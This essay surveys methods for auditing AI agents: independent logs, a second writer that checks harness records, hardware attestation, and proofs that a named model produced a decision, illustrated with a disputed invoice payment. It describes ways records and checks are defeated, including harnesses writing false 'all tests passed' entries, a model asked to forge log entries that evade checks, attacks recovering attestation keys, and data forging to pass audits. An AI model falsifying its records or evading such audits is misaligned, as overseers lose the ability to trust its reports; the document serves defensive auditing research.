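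### Testing the assumptions

The gateway and the permission server in this example belong to other teams at the same firm. Their logs are independent enough if the firm's management is checking the team that runs the agent. An outsider who suspects the firm itself should treat all three logs as the audited party's own, in which case Zhao's proof rules out a verdict of "supported". The supplier in the invoice case is better off because a bank outside the company records the payments.

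Independent writers can also produce faulty records. A gateway that stops logging while it restarts could make an incomplete agent log look complete. Zhao also assumes that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's owner, but it could have come from someone who stole the password.

The least realistic assumption is that the audited party never invents an action, since a faulty or dishonest harness can write anything to the log. The main result holds without this assumption. If harnesses can also invent entries, even more histories fit the same log, so the log still can't support the claim.

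However, the claim becomes harder to contradict. The gateway shows that somebody sent email 23 from the agent's account, but only the agent's log shows that the agent sent it. If that log entry could be false, the sender of email 23 is as uncertain as the sender of the unlogged email. An auditor can usually accept an entry that counts against the company that wrote it, but an employee might alter the log to blame the agent for an email the employee sent.

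### What real harnesses record

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, mostly coding tools, to see whether each keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. None does. Thirteen keep nothing like it, and the other three keep an append-only log that the framework itself writes. One of those three adds a checksum, which the framework also computes.

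A language model did the reading and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed with fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and gave partial credit on the other. Human reviewers sided with the first model on that disputed case but didn't check the other fifteen. The study leaves out closed-source products such as Claude Code, and a company's accounting software might keep better records than coding tools.

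The team then ran five of the harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreate failures from real production incidents, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of software bugs. The team ran each harness on each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5 and twice with DeepSeek V4 Pro. They also ran three of the harnesses twice on each task with GPT-5.5, for a total of 364 runs.

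In a separate test, the team added a hash chain to a harness called aider and made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a sentence the model never wrote, claiming that every test had passed. All 28 records passed the hash chain's verification because the chain had covered the false entries since aider wrote them.

SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, leaves some tool calls out of its records even when nobody tampers with them. It accepts only one call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and requests a single call, then saves a record that contains neither the reply nor the rejection. The same happens when a call includes an argument it doesn't accept. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the 412 calls the model sent were missing from the records, and 19 of the runs had at least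 one call missing.

Nothing in these records is false, but they leave out what the model tried to do. If an accounts agent requested three payments at once and the harness refused them, a log like this would show only the payment that came next. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

### What readers notice

A reader who can't verify a record might still notice that something looks wrong. To test this, the team took 115 records from the Claude Sonnet 5 runs and altered a copy of each by removing, rewriting or inventing one entry. Three models read each original and its altered copy in separate sessions. Twenty people also judged the records, with a majority of three deciding each one.

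| Reader | Altered records flagged | Records with a removed entry flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 39% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 22% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 83% | 42% |
| People | 37% | 35% | 10% |

Gemini scored high largely because it flagged records too readily, including two in five unaltered ones. DeepSeek flagged records with a removed entry hardly more often than unaltered ones. The alterations were careful. The team had fixed its altering script five times, until a Claude model that saw both copies could no longer reliably pick out the altered one. Readers would probably catch clumsier changes more often.

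The models did just as poorly on the records that aider had falsified while it ran. When asked directly whether each record was faithful, Claude doubted 7 of the 14 that were missing a reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek doubted more of the faithful records than of those missing a reply. Both models did better with the invented sentence, which Claude flagged every time and DeepSeek flagged 11 times out of 14. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

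The three models correctly named the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs when they read the record, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code. They were much worse at judging their evidence. Claude said 87% of the passages it cited rested on something other than the agent's own words, but the true figure was 69%. Gemini said 96%, and the true figure was 41%. A fluent and correct explanation of a run is therefore weak evidence that anyone has confirmed the record behind it.

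A more capable model may find more inconsistencies in a record, but some omissions don't create any. If the record would be identical if the missing event had never happened, no reader can detect the omission from the record alone.

### A second writer

Dai and colleagues propose a second writer, which keeps its own account of the run outside the harness. A harness has to call the model, and it has to act on its environment, for example by starting programs and changing files. The second writer records events at both of these boundaries. The method works like this:

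1. A proxy between the harness and the model logs every request and every reply.
2. The sandbox in which the harness runs logs every program that starts, the code each returns when it finishes, and every file that changes.
3. Another program copies the harness's record as the harness writes it, so that any later edit is visible.
4. All of this goes into a hash-chained ledger that the harness can't alter, and an outside service timestamps the latest hash.
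5. After the run, a script splits the harness's record into pieces, each containing some text from the model, the arguments of one tool call or the output of one tool.
6. A forward check looks in the record for each piece of model traffic in the ledger. A missing piece is an omission.
7. A reverse check looks in the ledger for each piece of the record. A piece that isn't there is an invention or a rewrite.

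The checks compare text exactly, so they don't depend on a reader's judgement. The mechanism takes about 230 lines of code, plus a short rule for splitting each record format. It also needs a list of exemptions for text that harnesses legitimately write themselves, such as a note that a run has ended.

In the invoice case, the agent can read the supplier's warning only if the harness sends it to the model. If it does, the warning appears in the proxy's log, and the forward check shows that it is missing from the record. If the harness never sends the warning, it appears in neither the log nor the record, and the auditor would need the mail server's log to learn that it had arrived.

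### How well the checks worked

On the 28 records that aider falsified as it ran, the forward check found all 14 missing replies and the reverse check found all 14 invented sentences. The other tests used records that the team altered afterwards:

| Records | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 runs, used to develop the rules | 98 of 115 | not measured |
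| DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 at first, 1 of 115 after new exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | none of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, the other two harnesses | 52 of 56 | none of 56 |

The false alarms on the DeepSeek runs occurred because the last tool output of a run often doesn't go back to the model, so it appears in the record but not in the proxy's log. The team had planned an exemption for this in one record format and extended it to two more after seeing the results. The drop from 37 false alarms to 1 therefore shows that the rules can fit records the team had already read, but it doesn't show how they would perform on new ones.

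The GPT-5.5 runs are better evidence on that question, because the team fixed every rule and exemption before any of those records existed. The reverse check raised no false alarms on the first 84 unaltered records. The forward check flagged 15 of them, all SWE-agent records that were in fact missing tool calls. To test whether the rules were too lenient, the team also compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different task, and the reverse check flagged every one.

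For the other two harnesses, five of the 52 successes depend on a correction the team made to its scoring script after the runs. There were no false alarms in 140 records, but the true rate could still be around 2%, or 20 per thousand invoices.

### Attacks on the second writer

Dai and colleagues next gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exemptions and the ledger's contents. In two rounds of 50 records each, they asked it to add one false entry to each record that the checks would not detect. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed. In the other 35, the model copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, and all 35 passed the reverse check, which tests only whether the ledger contains the text. A dishonest harness could likewise copy a real "account confirmed" from one invoice into the entries for another.

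A stricter version of the check lets each ledger entry match only one entry in the record. At first it made an exception for repeated messages, which let through 12 of the 16 copied sentences in the first round. The team narrowed the exception by changing one line of code and told the attacker about the change. In the second round, the stricter check caught all 50 attempts. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from the cline harness, while the original check had flagged none.

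A harness could also try to bypass the second writer. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the proxy was the harness's only connection to the outside, and the database didn't let the harness write entries in the second writer's name. No connection bypassed the proxy in any of these runs.

A false result is harder to detect when the harness both writes it in the record and sends it to the model. The team built a harness that did this, replacing the output of failed tests with a message that they had passed. The message appeared in both the proxy's log and the record, so comparing the two could not expose it. But the sandbox had logged each test program's exit code, which showed whether the test had failed. Checking the record against these codes exposed the false result in all 11 runs in which a test failed, and raised no false alarms in 14 runs in which the harness reported results accurately.

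In the invoice case, the harness might send the model a message saying that the bank had matched the supplier's name to the new account when the bank had reported that they did not match. The proxy would log the false message, and no program's return code would show that it was false. The auditor would need the bank's own record of its reply or a receipt signed by the bank.

The method depends on the operator being honest, because whoever runs the sandbox can rewrite the ledger. The model's provider may keep copies of the calls that the operator can't change. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the first three harnesses' GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of the 584 calls, and those 426 also matched.

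The team requested each copy by its identifier, so the comparison shows that the calls in the ledger were genuine. It doesn't show that the ledger included every call. If the operator had deleted a call from both the ledger and the record, an auditor would need the provider's own list of calls to find it. The company might also have made calls through another provider or a second account.

### PeerReview and accountable virtual machines

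Keeping a second account of the same events is an older idea. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for networks of computers whose owners don't trust one another. Each computer keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives. With each message, it sends a signed hash of its log that covers the message. The receiver logs the message and returns a signed hash of its own log, so each side can prove that the other logged the exchange.

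Other computers act as witnesses. They collect these signed hashes, ask for the log and check that it forms a single chain containing all of them. They then replay the logged inputs on a trusted copy of the software, and any output that differs from the log proves that the computer misbehaved. The replay requires software that always produces the same output from the same inputs. Each computer must also either be honest or have at least one honest witness.

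Under this scheme, the company would have to acknowledge the supplier's warning by signing a hash of a log that included the warning. It could not later produce a log that left the warning out. If the company didn't reply, the supplier could ask the witnesses to demand an acknowledgement. If the company still refused, it would remain under suspicion, but nobody could prove misbehavior, because a network fault can look the same from outside.

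Two dishonest parties can leave messages that passed only between them out of their logs. Witnesses also cannot tell whether information from outside the network is true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Network traffic also increases substantially, rising from an average of 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second in an email system with five witnesses for each computer.

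PeerReview has to be closely integrated with the software it checks, which usually means modifying the source code. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues) avoids this by running unmodified software inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer. The layer beneath the software records every message and every unpredictable input, such as the exact timing of a signal from the hardware. An auditor then replays the recording on a reference copy of the machine. The auditor doesn't have to trust the recorder, because a log that misreports a message will conflict with signed hashes that other people hold, and if the log omits a change to the software, the replay will produce different messages.

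The team applied this to cheating in the online game Counterstrike. All 26 cheats they examined had to run inside the virtual machine, so a replay would expose them, which the team confirmed by testing four. However, a determined player could redesign 22 of the 26 to work from outside, for example by feeding false mouse movements into the machine. Recording reduced the game's frame rate by 13% and produced 148 megabytes of compressed data an hour. A full audit took about as long as the game. An auditor can save time by replaying only parts of the recording, but will then miss any cheating in the other parts.

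A virtual machine could record an agent's harness in the same way. The model's replies would arrive as messages, so the auditor could replay the harness without running the model again. Replaying an unmodified copy of SWE-agent would reveal no fault, because the reference copy drops the same tool calls. But the auditor could still find the missing calls by comparing the model's replies in the recording with SWE-agent's own record. *Hearsay*'s method is much simpler because it only compares text. It can detect a false record but doesn't test whether the harness ran the software it was supposed to run.

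### Costs and blind spots

A second writer adds fairly little overhead. The proxy in *Hearsay* added about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger needed only 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked, but the implemented version used 2.78 times as much because two of the harnesses rewrote their entire record after every step and the ledger kept each new version.

Privacy is a bigger problem, because the proxy stores everything the agent read and wrote. The company now has a second copy of its suppliers' bank details and correspondence to protect and eventually erase. Zhao recommends that a second writer keep only the fields an auditor needs for the verdict, with limits on access and storage time. For payments, those fields could be the date, the amount, the account and a reference to the approval. An auditor could use this record to find an unlogged payment, but would need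 a record of what the agent read to find an unlogged warning.

Replaying software exposes even more, because the auditor sees everything the software did. In PeerReview, Haeberlen and colleagues advise leaving out any part of the system that handles encryption keys or readable private data. A recording of a virtual machine covers everything inside it, so the company would have to run the agent alone on a virtual machine and limit who could audit the recording.

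If the company and the second writer collude, they can produce matching false accounts. A proxy run by the company's own staff therefore protects the company against a faulty harness, but gives the supplier little protection against the company. Hardware attestation can show outsiders which software the proxy runs. Combining records from parties with different interests, such as the bank, the model's provider and the supplier, is also safer because the company would have to persuade all of them to lie.

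No gateway can record an action that takes another route. The agent might pay with a company card, or ask a clerk to make the transfer. The company can close some of these routes by letting only the gateway hold the bank's credentials and by blocking the harness's other connections, as *Hearsay* did. But it can't close every route. If the supplier phoned an employee with its warning, the warning never passed through the proxy or the mail server.

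The company can instead narrow its claim to what an independent party can see. To support the claim that every payment it made in March met version 7 of its policy, an auditor would need a list of all its accounts and cards, which only the company could supply. The claim that every payment from one named account met version 7 is easier to support, because the bank can list those payments and the suppliers can say which of the accounts they had confirmed.

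## Proving that the model produced the recorded decision

Even if the log includes everything the agent read and did, the supplier may doubt that the model named in the record made the decision. The company may have used a cheaper model, or a clerk may have typed "pay". If the company rents access to a model, the provider could have substituted a cheaper one without telling the company. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways for a provider to save money unnoticed, including running a smaller model, rounding the weights to fewer bits, skipping layers, shortening the context and returning a cached answer to a similar request.

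### The claim as an equation

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as

y = F(W, x, r),

where W stands for the model's weights, x for the input, r for the random seed and y for the output. F is the procedure that turns the first three into the fourth. The party that holds the weights publishes a commitment C_W to them in advance, and the company commits to the input. The claim is that the values inside these commitments satisfy the equation. Solberg requires a seed that the server didn't choose, which guards against re-runs.

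F has to specify exactly how the software splits text into tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes), how it rounds numbers, how it picks each token and when it stops. If F leaves any of these open, more than one answer may satisfy the equation.

There are three main ways to check the claim, and each asks the checker to trust something different:

| Method | What the checker needs | What the checker trusts | Cost per answer |
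|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | The weights, the full input and the seed | Its own copy of the software, and a tolerance for rounding | Up to one more run |
| Attestation | The expected hash of the software | The chip's maker, and whoever can physically reach the chip | Little more than the original run |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The commitments and the proof | Cryptographic assumptions and the proof-checking software | Dozens of times the original run |

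### Running the model again

In re-execution, someone else loads the committed weights, supplies the same input and seed, and compares the answer with the recorded one. The answers may differ even if nobody cheated. Most models use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a format keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding a second 4 does the same. Adding the two 4s together first gives a total of 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

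A model adds up thousands of numbers for every token, and the order can depend on the GPU program and on how many requests the server is processing together. Changing the order can change the rounding, which makes tiny differences in the results. These are usually harmless, but if "hold" and "pay" have nearly equal scores, they can change which one the model chooses. Each token also depends on the earlier ones, so one changed token can change everything after it. According to Solberg, the GPU programs in current use do not fix the order of every addition, so a checker has to allow for some variation.

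*TopLoc* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) verifies which model produced an answer by comparing activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. It uses a locality-sensitive hash, which gives similar results for similar inputs, because the slightest rounding difference would completely change an ordinary hash. The provider sends the hash with its answer, and the checker runs the model on the same text and tests whether its own activations are close enough. The conference version, *TOPLOC*, reports that the method detected every unauthorised change of model, prompt or numerical precision in its tests and raised no false alarms, even across different types of GPU.

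Those tests do not show how well the method would detect a cheat designed to evade it. In one simple cheat, a clerk writes "pay", and the company then runs the named model over the finished text and hashes the activations. The hash is genuine even though the model didn't choose the word. The checker must therefore also test whether the model would have picked those tokens.

*DiFR* tests this by using the same seed as the provider. Suppose the model gives "hold" a probability of 90%, and the seed produces a random number between 0 and 1. The software outputs "hold" if the number is below 0.9 and "pay" otherwise. On the checker's machine, rounding might move the limit to 0.9003, which changes the output only if the number falls between 0.9 and 0.9003, or 3 times in 10,000. If the provider had used a model with coarsely rounded weights, its limit might have been 0.87, and 3% of tokens would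 differ. Over 300 tokens, the checker would expect about 9 mismatches from the altered model and 0.1 from an honest one.

In *DiFR*'s tests, 300 tokens were enough to detect weights rounded to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999. This means that a randomly chosen altered run looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest run more than 99.9% of the time. The false-alarm rate is a separate measure that depends on where the checker sets the threshold for suspicion.

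An invoice decision may be a single word. In the example above, the altered model would still produce the same word as the unaltered one 97% of the time, so a match would be very weak evidence. The checker also needs either the model's written reasoning or a version of *DiFR* that compares activations and reaches the same AUC with two tokens. This version requires the provider to send extra data, though 25% to 75% less than earlier methods.

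These methods suit an auditor who can obtain the weights. Song points out that customers of closed models never have the weights, and may also lack the full context and the seed. Another approach, refereed delegation, has several parties run the model and a referee resolve any disagreements. At least one of the parties must be honest, and Solberg notes that the computation must also be exactly repeatable.

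### Checking part of a run

A checker can save work by recomputing only part of a run. The provider commits to all the intermediate values as soon as it has finished, using a Merkle tree. The checker then picks some of them at random, and the provider opens those. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong and the checker tests k random pieces, the chance of catching the provider is

1 − (1 − σ)^k.

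A few tests are enough to detect a provider that substitutes a smaller model, because it gets nearly every piece of the computation wrong, but they will almost certainly miss a single altered step among a million.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which the provider commits to the whole run, then opens the values along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking a proof took 12.44 milliseconds. Each proof is about 3.4 megabytes because it includes the weights along the path, so the provider reveals a little of its model with each proof. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems has proposed a similar commit-and-audit protocol, CommitLLM, for models with public weights, which can be revealed without harm.

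### Attestation by hardware

With attestation, a chip vouches for the run. The company runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, the protected part of a processor that also appeared among the defences against double signing. The evidence comes about in four steps:

1. When the protected program starts, the chip hashes its code and settings. This hash is called the measurement.
2. The program loads the weights, checks them against C_W, reads the input and runs the model.
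3. The program computes h = H(C_W, x, y, n), where n is a nonce chosen by the supplier or another outside party.
4. The chip signs the measurement and h together, using a key that its manufacturer has certified. The signed statement is called a quote.

The verifier checks the manufacturer's certificate, checks that the measurement matches the expected program's, and recomputes h from the disclosed input and output. If h left out the input and output, the company could attach a genuine quote to any answer. The nonce shows that the quote is recent, as with signed approvals.

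The protected program must compute h itself. If it accepted a hash from the harness, the harness could have the chip sign a false answer. The measurement must also cover everything that can affect the answer, including the software on the GPU. Since the measurement is only a hash, someone has to build the program from its published source code and confirm that the build's hash matches.

Signing a quote takes little time compared with running a large model, so attestation is practical for every decision a busy agent makes. Providers have another reason to use such hardware. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the technique as a way to protect its model weights and its users' data. Song objects that the verifier must instead trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and trust that the chip won't leak secrets to someone measuring it from outside. Attestation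 also works only on certain chips.

Three attacks published in 2025 relied on physical access to a server to place a small circuit board between its processor and memory. The processor encrypts what it stores in memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. WireTap recorded these values on an Intel server and used the repetitions to recover the key that signs the quotes. Battering RAM used a device costing about $50 to redirect protected memory addresses on Intel and AMD machines. TEE.fail extended the recording attack to newer servers with DDR5 memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. With the recovered keys, the researchers could make a model appear to be running on protected Nvidia hardware when it wasn't.

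A company with such a key could use an ordinary computer to sign a quote for any program and any answer. Intel and AMD replied that these products do not promise to prevent attacks that require physical access to the memory. That position makes sense for a customer who fears remote intruders, but it does little to reassure the supplier, because the party it suspects may own the server. Attestation is more convincing if the company rents the machine from a cloud firm with no stake in the dispute and the supplier can confirm that the quote came from that firm's hardware.

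### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof lets the supplier check the equation without seeing the weights, running the model or trusting a chip. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, and it is much easier to check a product than to compute it. Suppose the company says that

(1 2; 3 4) × (5 6; 7 8) = (19 22; 43 50),

where semicolons separate the rows. The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10, and multiplies the second matrix by them, which gives 65 and 87. Multiplying the first matrix by these gives 239 and 543. Multiplying the company's answer by 1 and 10 also gives 239 and 543, so the answer passes. If the company had written 44 instead of 43, the last number would have been 544. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion.

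The company must fix its answer before it learns the random numbers, or it could tailor an error to them. Proof systems usually derive these numbers by hashing everything the prover has committed to so far, so no live exchange is needed and anyone can check the proof years later. Sable uses a more elaborate check, called sumcheck, that also works on committed values. It starts from the answer and works back through the layers until only claims about the committed weights and the prompt remain. Solberg calculates that a false claim has about a 2^−103 chance of passing.

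These checks use whole numbers modulo a prime p, which in Sable is 2,130,706,433. In this arithmetic, 5 and p + 5 are the same number, so a dishonest prover might pass off a huge score as a tiny one. Solberg therefore proves limits on every quantity in the model, so that no total can reach p.

Because the proof concerns whole numbers, the company must run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. This reduces accuracy. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, gives the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. The whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and school mathematics.

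### Proving times in November 2026

Anthropic published another system, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. It works with Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. The table compares FlashProve with Sable and zkLLM, a 2024 system that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* used as its baseline.

| System | Model size | Amount proved | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
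|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One full inference | 388 seconds | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 135 MiB | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average | 19 MB | 17 seconds |

The FlashProve average comes from its speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU, which it reaches by proving 24 requests together, so a whole batch takes nearly four minutes. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model. The startup Attestable says its system handles 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model, but it hasn't published its code. The system also uses whole numbers and accepts up to 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over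 inference*.

Proving still takes far more computing time than running the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary software, rising to 94 times under the heaviest load tested. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own whole-number version of the model. Solberg estimates that a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents, which is trivial beside a 4,800-euro payment. A company could also save the inputs and produce proofs only for disputed decisions, as long as it had made its commitments beforehand.

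By default, FlashProve checks only one token, the most likely one to follow the text in its window. That would suit a one-word decision, but the invoice, the policy and the correspondence would all have to fit into 1,024 tokens. An optional mode checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and Solberg notes that a truncated reply will pass as a complete one. Sable covers the whole reply, including the sampling and where the model stopped, and handles up to 16,384 tokens.

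Both systems prove what the whole-number version of the model answers. If the company produced its answer with ordinary floating-point software, it can prove that exact answer only when the whole-number version gives the same one. According to Solberg, the most likely token in FlashProve's version differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A one-word decision would therefore usually match, but a long reply seldom would. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's version at every token. For such replies the company would need FlashProve's looser mode, which gives weaker evidence because it allows some departures from the most likely token.

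The checker must also trust the proof software. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify FlashProve's protocol and one slow verifier. The fast verifier has no such guarantee, although it agreed with the slow one on every test proof. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system.

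### What stays hidden

FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture. Infobae reports that proof generation time might also reveal something about the weights, a risk Anthropic left for later work. Proof size can also reveal something about the model, though *NanoZK* (2026) proves each part of a layer separately, and each proof is 3.2 to 3.7 kilobytes whatever the model's dimensions. Its tests used only small dimensions, and proving attention, the step that relates the words of a text to one another, took longer as the dimensions grew.

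Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each reveals a little about the computation, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights completely. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public, and auditors whom the company allows to see its data.

A missing proof can also leak information. If a provider answers with ordinary software and then proves a whole-number version of the computation, the two results will sometimes disagree, and the provider won't be able to produce a proof. Whether they disagree depends on the model's hidden activations. Song shows that an observer who sends enough requests can learn from the pattern of failures.

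### Proofs that tolerate rounding

Song's system avoids this problem by proving facts about the floating-point run itself. The provider commits to the values its ordinary software produced, and a later proof checks randomly chosen blocks of the computation. Each check starts from the committed input to that block and allows only that block's rounding error, so errors don't build up from layer to layer. In tests on five models, all 1.85 million blocks of honest matrix multiplication passed.

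The number of samples needed depends on how many times a cheating provider could retry. If half of the computation is wrong, the chance of passing 105 random checks is 2^−105. After 2^64 attempts, the provider's chance of success is at most 2^−41. Song's default uses 105 samples for each of three groups of checks, or 315 in all.

But by the same default, a provider can skip almost half the computation, or replace almost half the tokens, and still pass. Song chose this limit to catch providers that switch to cheaper models, which affects most of the run, but it is poorly suited to a disputed decision. If the agent writes 200 tokens of reasoning and ends with "hold", changing that word to "pay" alters only 0.5% of the reply. Lowering the limit to 10% would take 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work, and the altered word would still pass. Song explicitly excludes small changes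 to the output from the system's guarantees.

The system is also at an earlier stage. Its main test used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds of GPU time. Song has not yet finished proving that the fastest version hides everything it should.

### Accountable algorithms

The idea of proving decisions to the people they affect is older than today's language models. In his 2015 doctoral thesis, *Accountable Algorithms*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll described a protocol for an authority, such as a tax office, that applies one secret policy to many people. It works like this:

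1. The authority publishes a commitment C_y to its policy y.
2. A person sends the authority their data x.
3. The authority computes the decision z = f(x, y) and sends z to the person.
4. The authority commits to x and z, and publishes both commitments in an append-only log, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed values satisfy z = f(x, y).
5. The person receives the random values for the commitments to x and z, and checks that they contain the right data and decision.

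The public can confirm that the authority applied the same policy to everyone, without learning the policy or anybody's data. In the invoice case, the company would be the authority and the supplier would be the person.

Kroll analyzed only how to catch a dishonest authority. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2018) requires a protocol to identify every party whose misconduct caused a violation, and nobody else. The original protocol fails that standard because anyone can falsely accuse the authority. A supplier could claim that it had submitted a different invoice, or that the company had told it "hold" when the log contained a commitment to "pay". A judge could not tell which of them was lying.

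A simpler example from the same paper shows why. Suppose a supplier sends an amount to both the company and a judge, and the company forwards its copy to the judge. If the two amounts differ, either the supplier sent different amounts or the company changed its copy. If the supplier has to sign the amount and the company has to forward the signature, the company can't alter the amount, so a mismatch must be the supplier's fault.

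Künnemann and colleagues repair Kroll's protocol in the same way. The person makes their own commitment to x, signs it and sends it with the data. The authority puts this signed commitment in the log and signs the result it returns. The person can no longer claim to have sent different data, because that data wouldn't match their signed commitment. They also can't invent a result, because they can't forge the authority's signature. The authority can't substitute another person's data. A judge needs only the log and the person's signed complaint, so a journalist or a regulator could act as the judge.

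They also tested a version in which the proof uses the person's commitment directly, which removes the need for two commitments to x. An automated prover confirmed that both versions identify the guilty party. The prover took about 97 minutes for the first version and 34 minutes for the second on a 2.7-gigahertz computer.

If somebody has corrupted the log, the judge may need an independent way to check whether the decision was correct. The authority can also stall by publishing an invalid proof. The person will reject it, but the protocol doesn't guarantee that the case will then finish. The automated check assumes the cryptography is perfect and leaves out Kroll's method of generating random numbers, which an agent's seed would require.

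### Certifying the wrong behaviour

A valid proof that a model paid an invoice doesn't show that the model is good at spotting fraud. An outside auditor could test the model beforehand, and proofs of inference could then show that the company was still using the tested version. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that workshop participants thought current methods could prove which version is running. Balan and colleagues proposed linking such proofs to others about a model's training and evaluation, but in 2025 they knew of no system that covered the whole chain.

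Cryptography alone doesn't ensure that a model's evaluation results will hold in use. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) studies schemes in which a company proves that its hidden model is accurate, fair or protective of privacy. Many of these schemes assume that a model that does well on the audit data will also do well on new data. This assumption fails if the company sees the audit data before it commits to the model.

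An insurer that wants to reject nearly every claim can put each audit case in its training data with the correct answer, then surround it with near copies that differ slightly in one feature and carry the label "deny". A decision tree trained on this data answers the audit cases correctly and denies almost everything else. The insurer can then give a valid proof that it trained the model on the committed data and that the model passed the audit. Luck and colleagues call this data forging.

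In experiments on six public datasets, a forged model could score above 99% on the audit data and below 30% on new cases. A similar attack on three of the datasets produced models that treated men and women almost equally in the audit and almost completely differently afterwards. Statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data didn't help, because the attacker could add more copies of the audit cases until the two sets looked alike.

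Their attack on privacy certification doesn't require the audit data. Differential privacy adds enough random noise during training to hide the effect of any one record. If the company includes the same person's record many times, the noise is too small to hide that person, but the proof of correct training is still valid.

Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three were vulnerable as designed. The other three left the timing of the audit unclear but suggested using public datasets, which a company could study in advance. The cryptography in these schemes was sound, but it certified a narrower claim than an auditor would want.

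The remedy is to carry out the steps in a safe order:

1. The company commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws fresh test cases at random.
3. The company proves how the committed model performs on them.

The paper bounds the chance that an inaccurate model passes an accuracy test. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t and accepts a measured rate of up to t + δ on n cases. A model whose true error rate exceeds t + 2δ then passes with probability at most 2e^(−2nδ²). With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.02, that is less than 1 in 1,000. An auditor who wants at most 5% errors would accept a measured rate of up to 7%, and could be confident that the true rate was no more than 9%.

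The auditor can't safely reuse the cases once the company has seen them, so each audit needs new ones. The remedy also doesn't fix the privacy certificate, because the company chooses the training data. Luck and colleagues suggest having each person sign their own record, which would expose duplicates, but leave the design to future work.

A company could also pass the audit with one model and use another for its customers. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) addresses this without requiring a proof for every answer. Each customer commits to their query when they send it, and an auditor later asks for proofs on a random sample of the real queries. The sample doesn't have to grow with the number of customers. Customers experienced a delay of about 0.23 seconds, and the audit took under ten seconds per query for a model with 42.5 million parameters. An earlier method, FairProof,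 took about four minutes per query for a model with only 130 parameters.

*OATH* tests whether a company treats groups of people equally. The auditor checks only a sample of the answers, so a few wrong ones can be missed. If the sample didn't include the supplier's invoice, the supplier would still need a separate proof for the decision on that invoice.

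## Whether the decision relied on what was recorded

Suppose the company proves that the named model received the invoice, with its changed bank details, and answered "hold". The supplier, who changed banks for ordinary reasons, suspects that the agent holds every large invoice from a small firm and that the bank details were an excuse. The proof can't settle this, because it shows that the bank details were in the context but not that they affected the answer.

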